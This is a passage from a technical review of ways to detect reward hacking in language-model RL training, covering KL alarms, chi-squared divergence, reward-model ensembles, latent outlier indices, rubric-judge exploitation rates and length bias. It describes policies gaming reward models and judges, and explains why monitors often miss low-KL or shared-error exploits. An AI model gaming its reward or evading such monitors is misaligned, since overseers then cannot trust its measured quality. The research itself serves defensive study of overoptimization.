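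The test used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, peak gold reward followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ with an $R^2$ of 0.992. Plain $\log M$ reached 0.990, so the square root is hard to confirm for that proxy, but the evidence for it was clearer with the two larger proxies when the labels had no noise. If $p$ is 1, the budget $\log M$ rises from 6.4 to 12.6 nats over that range, so 500 times as much data roughly doubles the safe drift.

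These experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates KL-penalised training, not reinforcement learning itself. KL rises much faster in reinforcement learning, so the budget in nats does not apply there. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of a gold score, and the same formula, $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$, fits them with half the error of a quadratic in KL.

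All of these studies identify a KL level at which the true score starts to fall. An engineer without a gold model doesn't know that level, so the growth rate of KL looks attractive as a warning sign.

### Estimating KL from samples

Nobody can sum over every possible response, so training code estimates KL from the tokens the policy happened to sample. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares the three usual estimators. With $\rho=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$ for a sampled token,

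$$k_1 = -\log\rho \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12(\log\rho)^2 \qquad k_3 = \rho - 1 - \log\rho$$

The average of $k_1$ equals the KL divergence, but individual values are often negative and largely cancel the positive ones. $k_2$ is never negative, but it is biased. $k_3$, the version in *DeepSeekMath*, adds $\rho-1$ to $k_1$. This term averages zero under the policy, so it adds no bias, and it reduces noise. Schulman measured all three on pairs of normal distributions.

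| True KL | Spread of $k_1$ | Spread of $k_2$ | Spread of $k_3$ | Bias of $k_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 nats | 20 times the KL | 1.42 times | 1.42 times | 0.2% |
| 0.5 nats | 2 times the KL | 1.73 times | 1.7 times | 25% |

The advantage of $k_3$ is large when the policy has barely moved, but its variance can be unbounded, as Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) show in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*. This problem does not appear with normal distributions this close together. Suppose the policy has cut a token's probability to 0.0001 where the reference gives it 0.5, but still samples it. Then $\rho$ is 5,000 and this one token contributes 4,990 nats. Averaged over a batch of 256 responses of 400 tokens each, it adds 0.049 nats per token, about ten times a true drift of 0.005. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*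 (2025) reports rare, extreme spikes of this kind in $k_3$ when training diffusion language models, which do not generate strictly left to right. The spikes also destabilised training in that case, because $k_3$ was part of the loss.

Amini and colleagues propose an estimator that computes the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at each position in a sampled response, summing over the whole vocabulary, and then adds these values across positions. The estimate is unbiased, and its variance is never higher than that of $k_1$. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, this estimator gave the most stable estimates of the methods they compared. It requires both models' full next-token distributions, whereas the other estimators need only the probability each model gives the sampled token.

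All of these readings assume that the current policy generated the tokens. The PyTorch documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that $k_3$ does not estimate KL in either direction on tokens from any other source. This affects runs that make several updates on one batch or generate rollouts with a slightly older copy of the policy.

An estimator that works well for plotting KL can also work poorly as a penalty. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) reports that $k_1$ has the right value but gives the wrong gradient when differentiated directly, while $k_2$ has the wrong value but the right gradient. Differentiating $k_3$ gives the gradient of the KL in the opposite direction, from the reference to the policy. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) also finds that $k_3$, as used in common GRPO implementations, has a biased gradient. The penalty in such a run therefore reduces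 a slightly different quantity from the one plotted.

### The growth rate as an alarm

Let $g_t$ be the growth rate of KL over the last $k$ steps. Comparing it with its value $k$ steps earlier gives the acceleration:

$$a_t = \frac{g_t - g_{t-k}}{k} = \frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - 2\,\mathrm{KL}_{t-k} + \mathrm{KL}_{t-2k}}{k^2}$$

Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, KL rises approximately with the square of the step number. An unpenalised run therefore has a positive $a_t$ from the beginning, which makes it harder to use a jump in $g_t$, or a sharply positive $a_t$, as a warning that the true score is about to fall.

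Putting $\mathrm{KL}_t = ct^2$ into the definitions gives $g_t = c(2t-k)$ and $a_t = 2c$, so the growth rate rises linearly and the acceleration is constant. Suppose the hypothetical run above reaches its gold peak of 54.6 nats at step 100, so that $c=0.00546$. With a ten-step window, the growth rate is 0.49 nats per step at step 50, 1.04 at the peak and 1.58 at step 150, while the acceleration is 0.011 throughout. Neither changes distinctively at step 100, so an engineer who didn't already know where the peak was couldn't identify it from them.

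Sampling noise makes the second difference less reliable. If the log-ratio of a whole response is normally distributed, as in Schulman's examples, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. For 256 responses at 54.6 nats, the standard error of the mean is then 0.65 nats. With ten-step windows, the error in the growth rate is about 0.09, which is tolerable, but the error in the acceleration is about 0.014, which is larger than the acceleration itself. Twenty-step windows cut that error to about 0.003, but the estimate then covers the last 40 steps, and many exploits can go from rare to dominant in that time.

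**Learning rate.** How well a fixed threshold on the growth rate works also depends on the learning rate. Suppose an engineer sets the alarm at 1 nat per step, so that it fires at step 97 in the example, just before the gold score peaks. If someone then halves the learning rate and $d$ grows half as fast, the gold score still peaks at 54.6 nats, but at step 200, when growth is only 0.53 nats per step. The alarm doesn't fire until step 371, by which time the run has lost 29% of its peak gold score. A limit on the KL level would have worked equally well in both runs.

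In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a stronger KL penalty made KL level off sooner but didn't change the gold score at any given KL. They liken the penalty to early stopping, and caution that this result may be sensitive to other settings. A KL growth rate near zero is therefore not reassuring, because KL can level off after the gold peak as easily as before it. Some training programs adjust the penalty during the run to hold KL near a target, so their KL curves mostly reflect those adjustments.

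The KL penalty itself also changes the policy. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts by how much reward varied across each prompt's rollouts. The gradient from the reward shrank as that variance fell, while the gradient from the KL and entropy terms stayed the same size. When all of a prompt's rollouts earn about the same reward, updates therefore come mainly from the KL and entropy terms, and a change in KL is weak evidence of what the policy is learning from the reward.

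The gold-model experiments do not show that KL accelerates before the gold score starts to fall. They plot gold score against KL and KL against training step, and they report the KL at which gold score peaks. None of them tests a fixed warning rule based on KL growth or acceleration by comparing the step at which it fires with the step at which the gold score starts to fall. KL's quadratic growth is a reason to expect little from such a test when overoptimization is gradual.

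A discrete exploit might look different because it takes over abruptly. In the two-behaviour model, KL rises by 0.36 nats over the 23 steps in which the exploit grows from 1% to 10% of rollouts, then by 2.4 nats over the next eight steps. KL does accelerate in this case, but at the same time as the exploit takes over.

### Hacks at small KL

Using KL divergence as a warning sign assumes that a policy must move some distance from the starting policy before it can do much damage. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this assumption can fail. They write the proxy reward as true utility plus an error, and ask how often the error takes extreme values under the starting policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its upper tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. When the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high expected proxy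 reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the true utility is light-tailed, its average under those policies ends up no better than under the starting policy.

The proof builds such a policy directly. Choose a large reward level $t$ and raise the probability of scoring above it to $c/t$. Expected reward rises by about $c$ or more, because the policy scores at least $t$ a fraction $c/t$ of the time. The cost is approximately

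$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{reward}>t)}$$

When $c=1$ and the chance of a reward above $t$ under the reference policy is $t^{-3}$ (a heavy tail), the KL divergence is 0.013 nats at $t=1{,}000$ and 0.00003 nats at $t=1{,}000{,}000$. If the chance is instead $e^{-t}$, the logarithm grows as fast as $t$, so the KL divergence stays near 1 nat as $t$ increases.

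The theorem shows that these policies exist, but training still has to find them. The first example requires responses that the reference policy produces once in a billion samples. At 256 rollouts per step, the first such response would be expected after about four million steps. Kwa and colleagues call the low-KL policies one family among many good solutions and say that the outcome depends on training dynamics.

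They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones. Rewards for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. An adversarial search for high-scoring token strings also found no way to gain much reward with little KL divergence. Using the best string 1% of the time would have required 13.35 nats for a reward gain of about 0.026. Pass-or-fail rewards, as in most coding runs, are bounded, so they cannot have heavy tails.

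Even light tails guarantee good outcomes only if the error is independent of the true utility, and the falling gold scores in the experiments of Gao and colleagues suggest that it isn't. Kwa and colleagues also say that when a controller caps KL, the policy may still raise its proxy reward by making each hack more extreme and letting quality fall elsewhere. The KL curve would then stay flat while the hacking got worse.

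In coding runs, KL divergence more commonly misses a hack because the exploit is short. One of the planted words in Prime Intellect's experiment went from appearing in 1.56% of stories to appearing in half. That increase accounts for only 1.4 nats per response, or 0.0035 nats per token over 400 tokens. The hypothetical run above drifts further than that in two steps near its peak. Gao and colleagues note more generally that a very small but well-targeted change could alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence.

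### Drift without hacking

Learning to solve problems legitimately also increases KL divergence from the reference policy, often by more than reward hacking does. If a policy goes from solving a problem 1% of the time to solving it 90% of the time, its KL on that prompt must be at least 3.8 nats. An exploit that grows from 0.1% to 50% of rollouts requires at least 2.8 nats. Reasoning training aims for improvements like the 1% to 90% gain on thousands of problems, and it also changes how the model writes out its reasoning, so a successful run should end far from its reference policy.

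Some current training methods remove the KL constraint, which makes a KL alarm even less reliable. *A Brief Analysis of KL Approximation Methods* (Hu, 2025) mentions DAPO, a variant of GRPO, as one of them. Without a constraint to limit KL, a threshold taken from a penalised run will probably trigger the alarm whether or not the policy is hacking. An engineer who wants to track KL must also keep the reference model loaded just to measure it.

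Training faults also set off alarms. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, course material on training from human feedback, a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model. KL is therefore worth plotting, but some alarms will come from real problems other than reward hacking.

The false alarm rate for KL divergence is unknown. Every proxy in the gold-model experiments was imperfect by design, so there were no clean runs on which to measure it.

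### Chi-squared divergence

If KL reacts too weakly to rare, strange responses, another distance might do better. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - 1\right]$$

KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself, minus one. A response that has become a thousand times more probable counts as 6.9 in the KL average and 999 in the chi-squared average. For an exploit that rises from 0.1% to 10% of rollouts, KL is 0.37 and chi-squared is 9.8.

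Chi-squared also comes with a guarantee. Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and measure each reward's gain $\Delta$ in its own standard deviations there. Then

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{true}} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\mathrm{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

As long as the bracket is positive, the true reward is above its starting value. However, a rule that stops training when the bracket reaches zero would be very prone to false alarms. Suppose both rewards are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, and the policy shifts towards high proxy reward as efficiently as possible. Then $\Delta_{\mathrm{proxy}}=\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ and $\chi^2=e^{2\,\mathrm{KL}}-1$, and the bracket reaches zero at about 0.9 nats, even though the true reward keeps rising throughout at 0.8 times the rate of the proxy.

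The exponential also makes chi-squared hard to measure. At 5 nats of such drift, chi-squared is about 22,000, and half of that comes from fewer than one in a thousand sampled responses. A batch of 256 will usually contain none of them, so the estimate will be far too low on most steps and enormous on a few.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested chi-squared divergence as a penalty rather than as a warning sign. In their language-model experiment, which also used a large reward model as the true reward, the starting policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. The best KL penalty reached 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty 16.94, so the choice of penalty mattered far less than having one.

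A larger difference appeared in tasks with many steps, where the experiments compared distance measured on the actions a policy chooses in each situation with distance that also covers the situations it ends up in. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy could stay close to the reference in every dose and still drive the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range, because small changes add up. The starting policy's true reward was −72.6 thousand. A KL penalty on actions gave −73.4 thousand, no improvement, while a KL penalty on situations and actions together gave −48.9 thousand and the chi-squared version gave −47.6 thousand. The two kinds of distance are equivalent for a chatbot that writes one response, but they can differ for an agent that works through many turns with tools, and the usual KL curve measures only the actions.

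## Disagreement among reward models and judges

Drift from the reference policy is harmful only if the scorer misjudges the responses the policy now writes. Disagreement among several scorers should reveal such errors more directly than KL divergence does, provided that reward models trained on the same preference data with different random seeds disagree about the unusual responses an exploit produces.

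### Private and shared errors

Suppose each of $K$ reward models gives a response its true quality plus two errors:

$$r_k = r^* + b + e_k$$

All the models share the error $b$, while $e_k$ is private to model $k$. If the private errors are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the squared spread $s^2$ averages $(1-1/K)\,\sigma^2$, which doesn't depend on $r^*$ or $b$. An exploit that works through $b$ raises every score by the same amount and leaves the spread unchanged.

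Using the ensemble's average score as the training reward makes this problem worse. Averaging five models cuts the variance of the private error to a fifth but leaves the shared error $b$ unchanged, so the errors left to exploit are mostly shared. A team that wants a warning of reward hacking can instead train on one model's score and hold out the others. The gap between the training model's score and the others' average then shows how much of the reward comes from the training model's private errors.

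Raw scores also need adjusting before they can be compared. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that the usual training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt therefore leaves the loss unchanged, so two models' scores can differ by a meaningless offset. Eisenstein and colleagues removed the offset by adding a term to the loss. For existing reward models, an engineer can take a fixed response generated by the starting policy and subtract each model's score for it from that model's other scores on the same prompt.

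Five scores give only a rough estimate of the variance for a single response, but the average variance over 256 responses has a standard error of about 4% if the private errors are normal. If exploit responses have three times the ordinary variance, a 1% hack share raises the average by 2%, which is too small to distinguish from noise, while a 10% share raises it by 20%, which is easy to see. In the two-behaviour model with very large groups, the hack share reaches 10% only eight steps before takeover.

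### Variance during training

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) published the first study of ensembles against overoptimization in language models, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used the proxy-and-gold design with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. In some experiments they mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human annotators. Each ensemble had five members, which started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training data.

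Coste and colleagues optimised the policy against three combinations of the scores:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \bar r \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_k r_k \qquad R_{\text{penalised}} = \bar r - \lambda s^2$$

The gap between the mean score and the lowest score also measures spread, so an engineer can plot it instead of the variance. With five members and normally distributed private errors, this gap averages about 1.16 standard deviations.

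Under best-of-n sampling, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models improved the final gold score by about 30% over a single model, or about 75% with noisy labels. The gold score did not fall with the worst-case and penalised rewards up to 12,500 samples per prompt, but it fell with the plain mean when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the worst-case and penalised rewards reduced overoptimization, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably reduced its performance.

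In the same experiments, when the policy maximised the members' mean reward, variance among the members almost tripled during PPO with clean labels and grew about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. The penalised reward limited the growth with noisy labels to about 20%. Variance also started much higher with noisy labels, so a fixed threshold from one set of reward models would not suit another. A team that includes a variance penalty in the reward can no longer use variance as an independent warning sign, because training then pushes it down directly.

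These results show that variance rises in runs that overoptimise, but not whether it rises early enough to be a useful warning. Coste and colleagues plotted gold score against KL divergence and reported how much the variance grew over the whole run, but they did not match the plot or the variance to the step at which the gold score peaked.

### Pretraining seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much reward models differ when they are fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out preference data. For summarising Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation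 of 0.8 percentage points.

The differences between the reward models appeared under optimisation, when one model selected the summary it scored highest out of 64 and the other models then scored that summary. The last column of the table shows the drop in score under models with the same pretraining as the first, divided by the drop under models with different pretraining.

| Reward model size | Score from the model that chose | From models with the same pretraining | From models with different pretraining | Share of the drop that shared pretraining reveals |
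|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 | 27% |
| 770 million | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 | 29% |
| 3 billion | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 47% |

An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed would therefore miss more than half of the disagreement here. This is probably because pretraining determines which features of a text a model represents, and so which shortcuts it can use when it learns to predict preferences. Models that share a pretraining run start fine-tuning from identical weights and are trained on the same comparisons, so they tend to adopt the same shortcuts. In the notation above, some of the error that would be private if the models were pretrained separately becomes part of the shared error $b$.

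Pretraining several models is very resource-intensive, and most later work has looked for ensembles that need fewer resources. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists several designs, including one model with multiple scoring heads, sets of small add-on weights called LoRA adapters, and averaging the weights of several reward models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three heads on a shared model reached a gold score similar to that of three full reward models. But a good gold score does not mean the heads disagree when the policy exploits them, and heads on one shared model can differ even less than separately fine-tuned copies. Averaging weights produces a single model with a single score, which leaves no disagreement to monitor.

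### Exploits on which every model agrees

Reward models pretrained with different seeds still shared large errors. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five behaviors that policies acquired whether they trained on one reward model or on an ensemble with varied pretraining. On a dialogue task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the preference data were formatted as lists, compared with roughly 50% of the policy's responses after training on the ensemble. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries of news articles became shorter and omitted numbers, so they contained fewer details that could be wrong.

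Eisenstein and colleagues explain this by arguing that ensembles express uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but express too little far from the training data. For example, suppose preferred responses are slightly longer, and five models each learn that one extra unit of length is worth about 0.50 points, give or take 0.05. For a response ten units longer than any in the data, they all add about 5 points and differ by only about 0.5. More data without responses of that length would reduce the disagreement further by making the estimated slope more precise, but it wouldn't correct the extrapolation.

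These were small models, but newer reward models still share biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues measured five high-quality reward models, including the state of the art, and found persistent problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. Models that all favour confident answers will not disagree about a policy that learns to sound confident. Retraining the scorers during the run may not help, because policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often converge on shared blind spots, according to a survey by Wang and colleagues.

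### Disagreement on good responses

Disagreement indicates uncertainty in the scores, which can occur with an excellent response as well as with a hack. In the summarisation experiment, for the 3-billion-parameter models, the gap between the score from the model that chose the summary and the scores from differently pretrained models grew from 0.15 with two candidates to 0.53 with 64. The differently pretrained models' scores also rose, from 0.67 for a random summary to 2.35, and a larger T5 evaluator preferred the chosen summaries to the starting policy's on 85% of prompts. The gap more than tripled while quality improved, so an alarm based on the gap would have been false if it was meant to detect a drop in quality. However, the larger evaluator was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the errors.

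Eisenstein and colleagues also tracked disagreement between reward models during reinforcement learning. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five summaries per prompt and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell during training, especially with a weak KL penalty and between reward models with different pretraining. They reported summary quality, as judged by larger models, only for the end of each run, so their results do not show whether agreement fell before quality did.

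Agreement on rankings can also fall because the policy has become more consistent, which is harmless. If the five responses vary in shared score with variance $v$, the correlation between two models' scores is $v/(v+\sigma^2)$. With $\sigma^2=0.25$, the correlation drops from 0.8 to 0.5 as $v$ falls from 1 to 0.25, even though no model has become less accurate. Since policies usually become more consistent during training, the spread of scores is a safer measure than the correlation of rankings.

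### Outliers inside one reward model

A single reward model can also reveal that a response is unfamiliar. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, trained a reward model that compresses each response into a short list of numbers, 128 in the best configuration, before computing the score. A penalty during training limits information in the list that does not help predict preferences. Responses that GPT-4 classed as overoptimised, for example because they were repetitive or needlessly cautious, tended to lie far from the starting policy's responses in the latent space these numbers define.

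Their Cluster Separation Index measures that distance in three steps. An algorithm first groups the current policy's responses into clusters $C_1,\dots,C_n$. The next step finds the distance $d_i$ from each cluster's centre to the nearest response from the starting policy. The index then weights each distance by the number of responses in the cluster:

$$\mathrm{CSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} |C_i|\, d_i$$

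In a run that trained on an ordinary reward model and used InfoRM only for monitoring, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. Similar jumps on sixteen prompt datasets coincided with outliers appearing. The published curves therefore show that the index rises when outliers become common. They do not show whether it rises before or after true quality falls, because these runs used human preference data and had no gold score. Miao and colleagues list latency as a limitation of the method.

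They also proposed a stopping rule, which halts training when the latest change in the index is more than ten times the average of all previous changes. This can catch a sudden jump but not steady acceleration. If successive changes are 1, 2, 3 and so on, the latest is always twice the earlier average, so the rule never halts training. It would probably miss the gradual overoptimization in the gold-model experiments.

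The method also depends on the compressed latent space. Miao and colleagues found outliers in an ordinary reward model that were not overoptimised, so the same index would raise false alarms there.

A follow-up paper, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), replaced clustering with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a response lies from the starting policy's average, adjusted for the natural spread in each direction. Across four language models and fifteen datasets, hacked responses lay much further out, while the trained policies' normal responses stayed close to the starting policy's. This is some evidence that ordinary improvement does not produce the same shift. The paper's warning measure is the share of responses so distant that chance would produce them less than 1% of the time. An unchanged policy would produce two or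 three such responses in a batch of 256, so an exploit used in 5% of responses should stand out clearly if all its responses are outliers.

But a response was labeled "normal" in this test if GPT-4 found none of the common hacking patterns in it. Most such responses probably resembled what the starting policy already wrote. A policy could also move away from the starting distribution by discovering a new and better way to answer, and the test does not cover that case.

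### Weak verifiers and a stronger panel

Judges that grade responses against a rubric, or list of criteria, can be compared in more detail. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies checked the results but never supplied the training reward. On the starting model's responses, the weak judge matched the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The stronger judge matched it on 92% of the criteria in each subject.

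The overall gap between two judges' scores is hard to interpret, because a lenient judge scores higher than a strict one even before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which measures this gap every 20 steps with a stronger second judge, avoids interpreting its size. Mahmoud and colleagues instead looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied since the last checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. Let $N=1$ for a newly credited criterion, $J=1$ if all three panel members reject it, and $w$ be its weight in the rubric. The exploitation rate is

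$$E_t = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

With the weak judge, the rate climbed from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science, with no upward trend. For larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate on medical questions with the weak judge also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

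The rate was high well before true quality began to fall. In the 7-billion-parameter medical run, the panel's score peaked at step 250, while an external medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. An alert threshold of 35% would have triggered in the first window of both weak-judge runs and never in the stronger-judge runs. But that threshold was chosen after seeing the results, and there was only one run per setting. It also mostly detects a poor judge, which a team could find before training by comparing judges on the starting policy's responses. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) instead plants known biases in a judge, which gives a more definite onset of hacking to measure against.

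The panel may also have been wrong to reject some credits. GPT-OSS-120B was about as accurate as the panel members when measured against pass-or-fail labels from medical and science experts. The 15–28% exploitation rate under that judge could therefore include legitimate improvements that the panel failed to recognise.

### The self-internalization gap

Running three frontier judges at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a signal that needs no outside judge. They show the current policy the rubric, sample ten responses to each of 300 prompts, and then compare how probable the policy finds those responses with and without the rubric in view:

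$$\Delta = \mathrm{average}\left[\ell_{\text{prompt only}}(o) - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}(o)\right]$$

Here $o$ is a response sampled with the rubric in view, and $\ell$ is its average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative. At −0.1, a typical token is about 11% more probable when the policy can see the rubric. A value closer to zero means that the policy's answers without the rubric have become more like the ones it writes with it. If training instead teaches tricks that only fool the judge, the two kinds of answers should stop becoming more similar.

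The gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 within each of the four main runs. Much of that correlation could come from both rising early in the runs, so the timing of the peaks is more informative.

| Policy in the medical, weak-judge setting | Peak of the self-internalization gap | Peak of the panel's score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | step 250 | step 250 |
| 14 billion | step 200 | step 200 |
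| 32 billion | step 325 | step 400 |

For the two smaller policies, the signal coincides with the downturn, and a live alarm would come later because a peak is only recognisable after the curve has fallen. Waiting for two lower readings, taken 25 steps apart, would put the alarm 50 steps after the downturn. The last checkpoint for the 32-billion-parameter policy was at step 400, before the panel's score had time to fall, so the early peak could be 75 steps of warning or a false alarm.

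The signal is still useful for choosing a checkpoint. Stopping at its peak lost at most 0.13% of the best panel score, while stopping at the peak of the training reward, which came near the end of every run, lost 0.45–1.81%. Response length did not explain the result, because responses grew most in the weak-judge runs, where the gap stalled or reversed.

The gap could be misleading if a policy found a better way to answer than the one it uses when shown the rubric, because its ordinary answers would then move away from the rubric-guided ones and the gap would widen. This is very unlikely to have happened in the weak-judge runs, where rubric-guided answers scored far above ordinary ones throughout.

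The self-internalization gap also cannot detect flaws in the rubric itself. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the gap kept closing until the final checkpoint. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but the same three models preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% of prompts when judging without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. In the rubrics Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, about 90% of the weight rewarded including something, and only about 9% covered errors or unwanted content. Judges from three companies agreed closely while they shared a rubric, so detecting this kind of hack would require at least one judge that scores without it. Mahmoud and colleagues report the rubric-free preference only for trained checkpoints against the starting model,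 so it is unclear how early in a run such a judge would have detected the problem.

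## Response length: padding, real reasoning and shortcuts

In the rubric experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, training made answers wordier and less accurate. Mean response length reveals the added words, but it also rises in runs that go well. Responses may grow because the judge gives long answers higher scores, because the loss function penalises long wrong answers too lightly, or because longer reasoning solves more problems. Only the first is reward hacking, and some exploits make responses shorter.

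### Judges that score long answers higher

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the reward gained in training came from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO against reward models for three datasets: WebGPT (open-ended questions), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (synthetic dialogues). They then sorted responses into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bucket. If bucket $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ responses from both models, then

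$$\text{gain at matched length} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\right)$$

| Dataset | Mean tokens, before and after | Total reward gain | Gain at matched length | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

The WebGPT figure is rough because few responses before training were as long as those after it. With triple the KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15%. On Stack, responses started near the length limit and had little room to grow.

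Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Language models acting as annotators preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58% and 63% for ordinary training. These annotators may have a length bias, but length can't fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight samples from the starting model produced even longer answers that won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the length-only policy from producing repetitive filler, so it had to write more descriptive answers.

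The bias came from the reward models, whose scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72 within a batch. Balancing the lengths in the WebGPT preference data removed the correlation, but it also cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. In *ODIN* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues call verbosity the most common form of reward hacking in practice. They instead trained a reward model with two outputs, one of which absorbs the correlation with length, and used only the other to train the policy. They compared policies by plotting evaluation score against length, so a policy gets credit only for scoring higher at the same length. DeepSeek later addressed the problem in its data by keeping preferred and rejected responses at comparable lengths across the 66,000 pairs used for its helpfulness reward model (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

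When a judge rewards length, padding is the exploit, so mean length rises along with the share of responses that hack. Length could still rise before quality falls, but Singhal and colleagues compared models before and after training, which doesn't show how much earlier that might happen. Quality may also never fall. In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025), a direct bonus for length made responses much longer while benchmark accuracy stayed about the same.

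### A loss that penalises long wrong answers less

Length can grow even when the reward ignores it. GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response before averaging over the group. Leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, the gradient for a group of $G$ responses $o_1,\dots,o_G$ with lengths $|o_i|$ is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\nabla\log\pi(o_{i,t}) \;=\; \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}\,\nabla\log\pi(o_i)$$

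The ordinary policy gradient uses $A_i$ instead of $A_i/|o_i|$. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, and one has 500 tokens while the other has 2,000. Dividing by length gives each token a weight of −0.002 in the short answer and −0.0005 in the long one, so training pushes down the long answer's tokens a quarter as hard. Wrong answers therefore become longer, while correct answers become shorter because the tokens in a short correct answer get a larger push upward.

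In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias and proposed Dr. GRPO, which corrects it by dividing by a constant instead of the response's length. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with each method. Response length rose with reward under both methods, but under GRPO it kept rising after reward gains slowed. On the benchmarks, wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO. Liu and colleagues also found the same division by response length in five open-source PPO implementations.

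The overall mean can hide this bias. If an update multiplies each response's probability by roughly $1+\eta A/|o|$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, the Price equation gives the change in mean length:

$$\Delta\,\overline{|o|} \approx \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\frac{A}{|o|},\,|o|\right) = -\eta\;\overline{|o|}\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{A}{|o|}\right]$$

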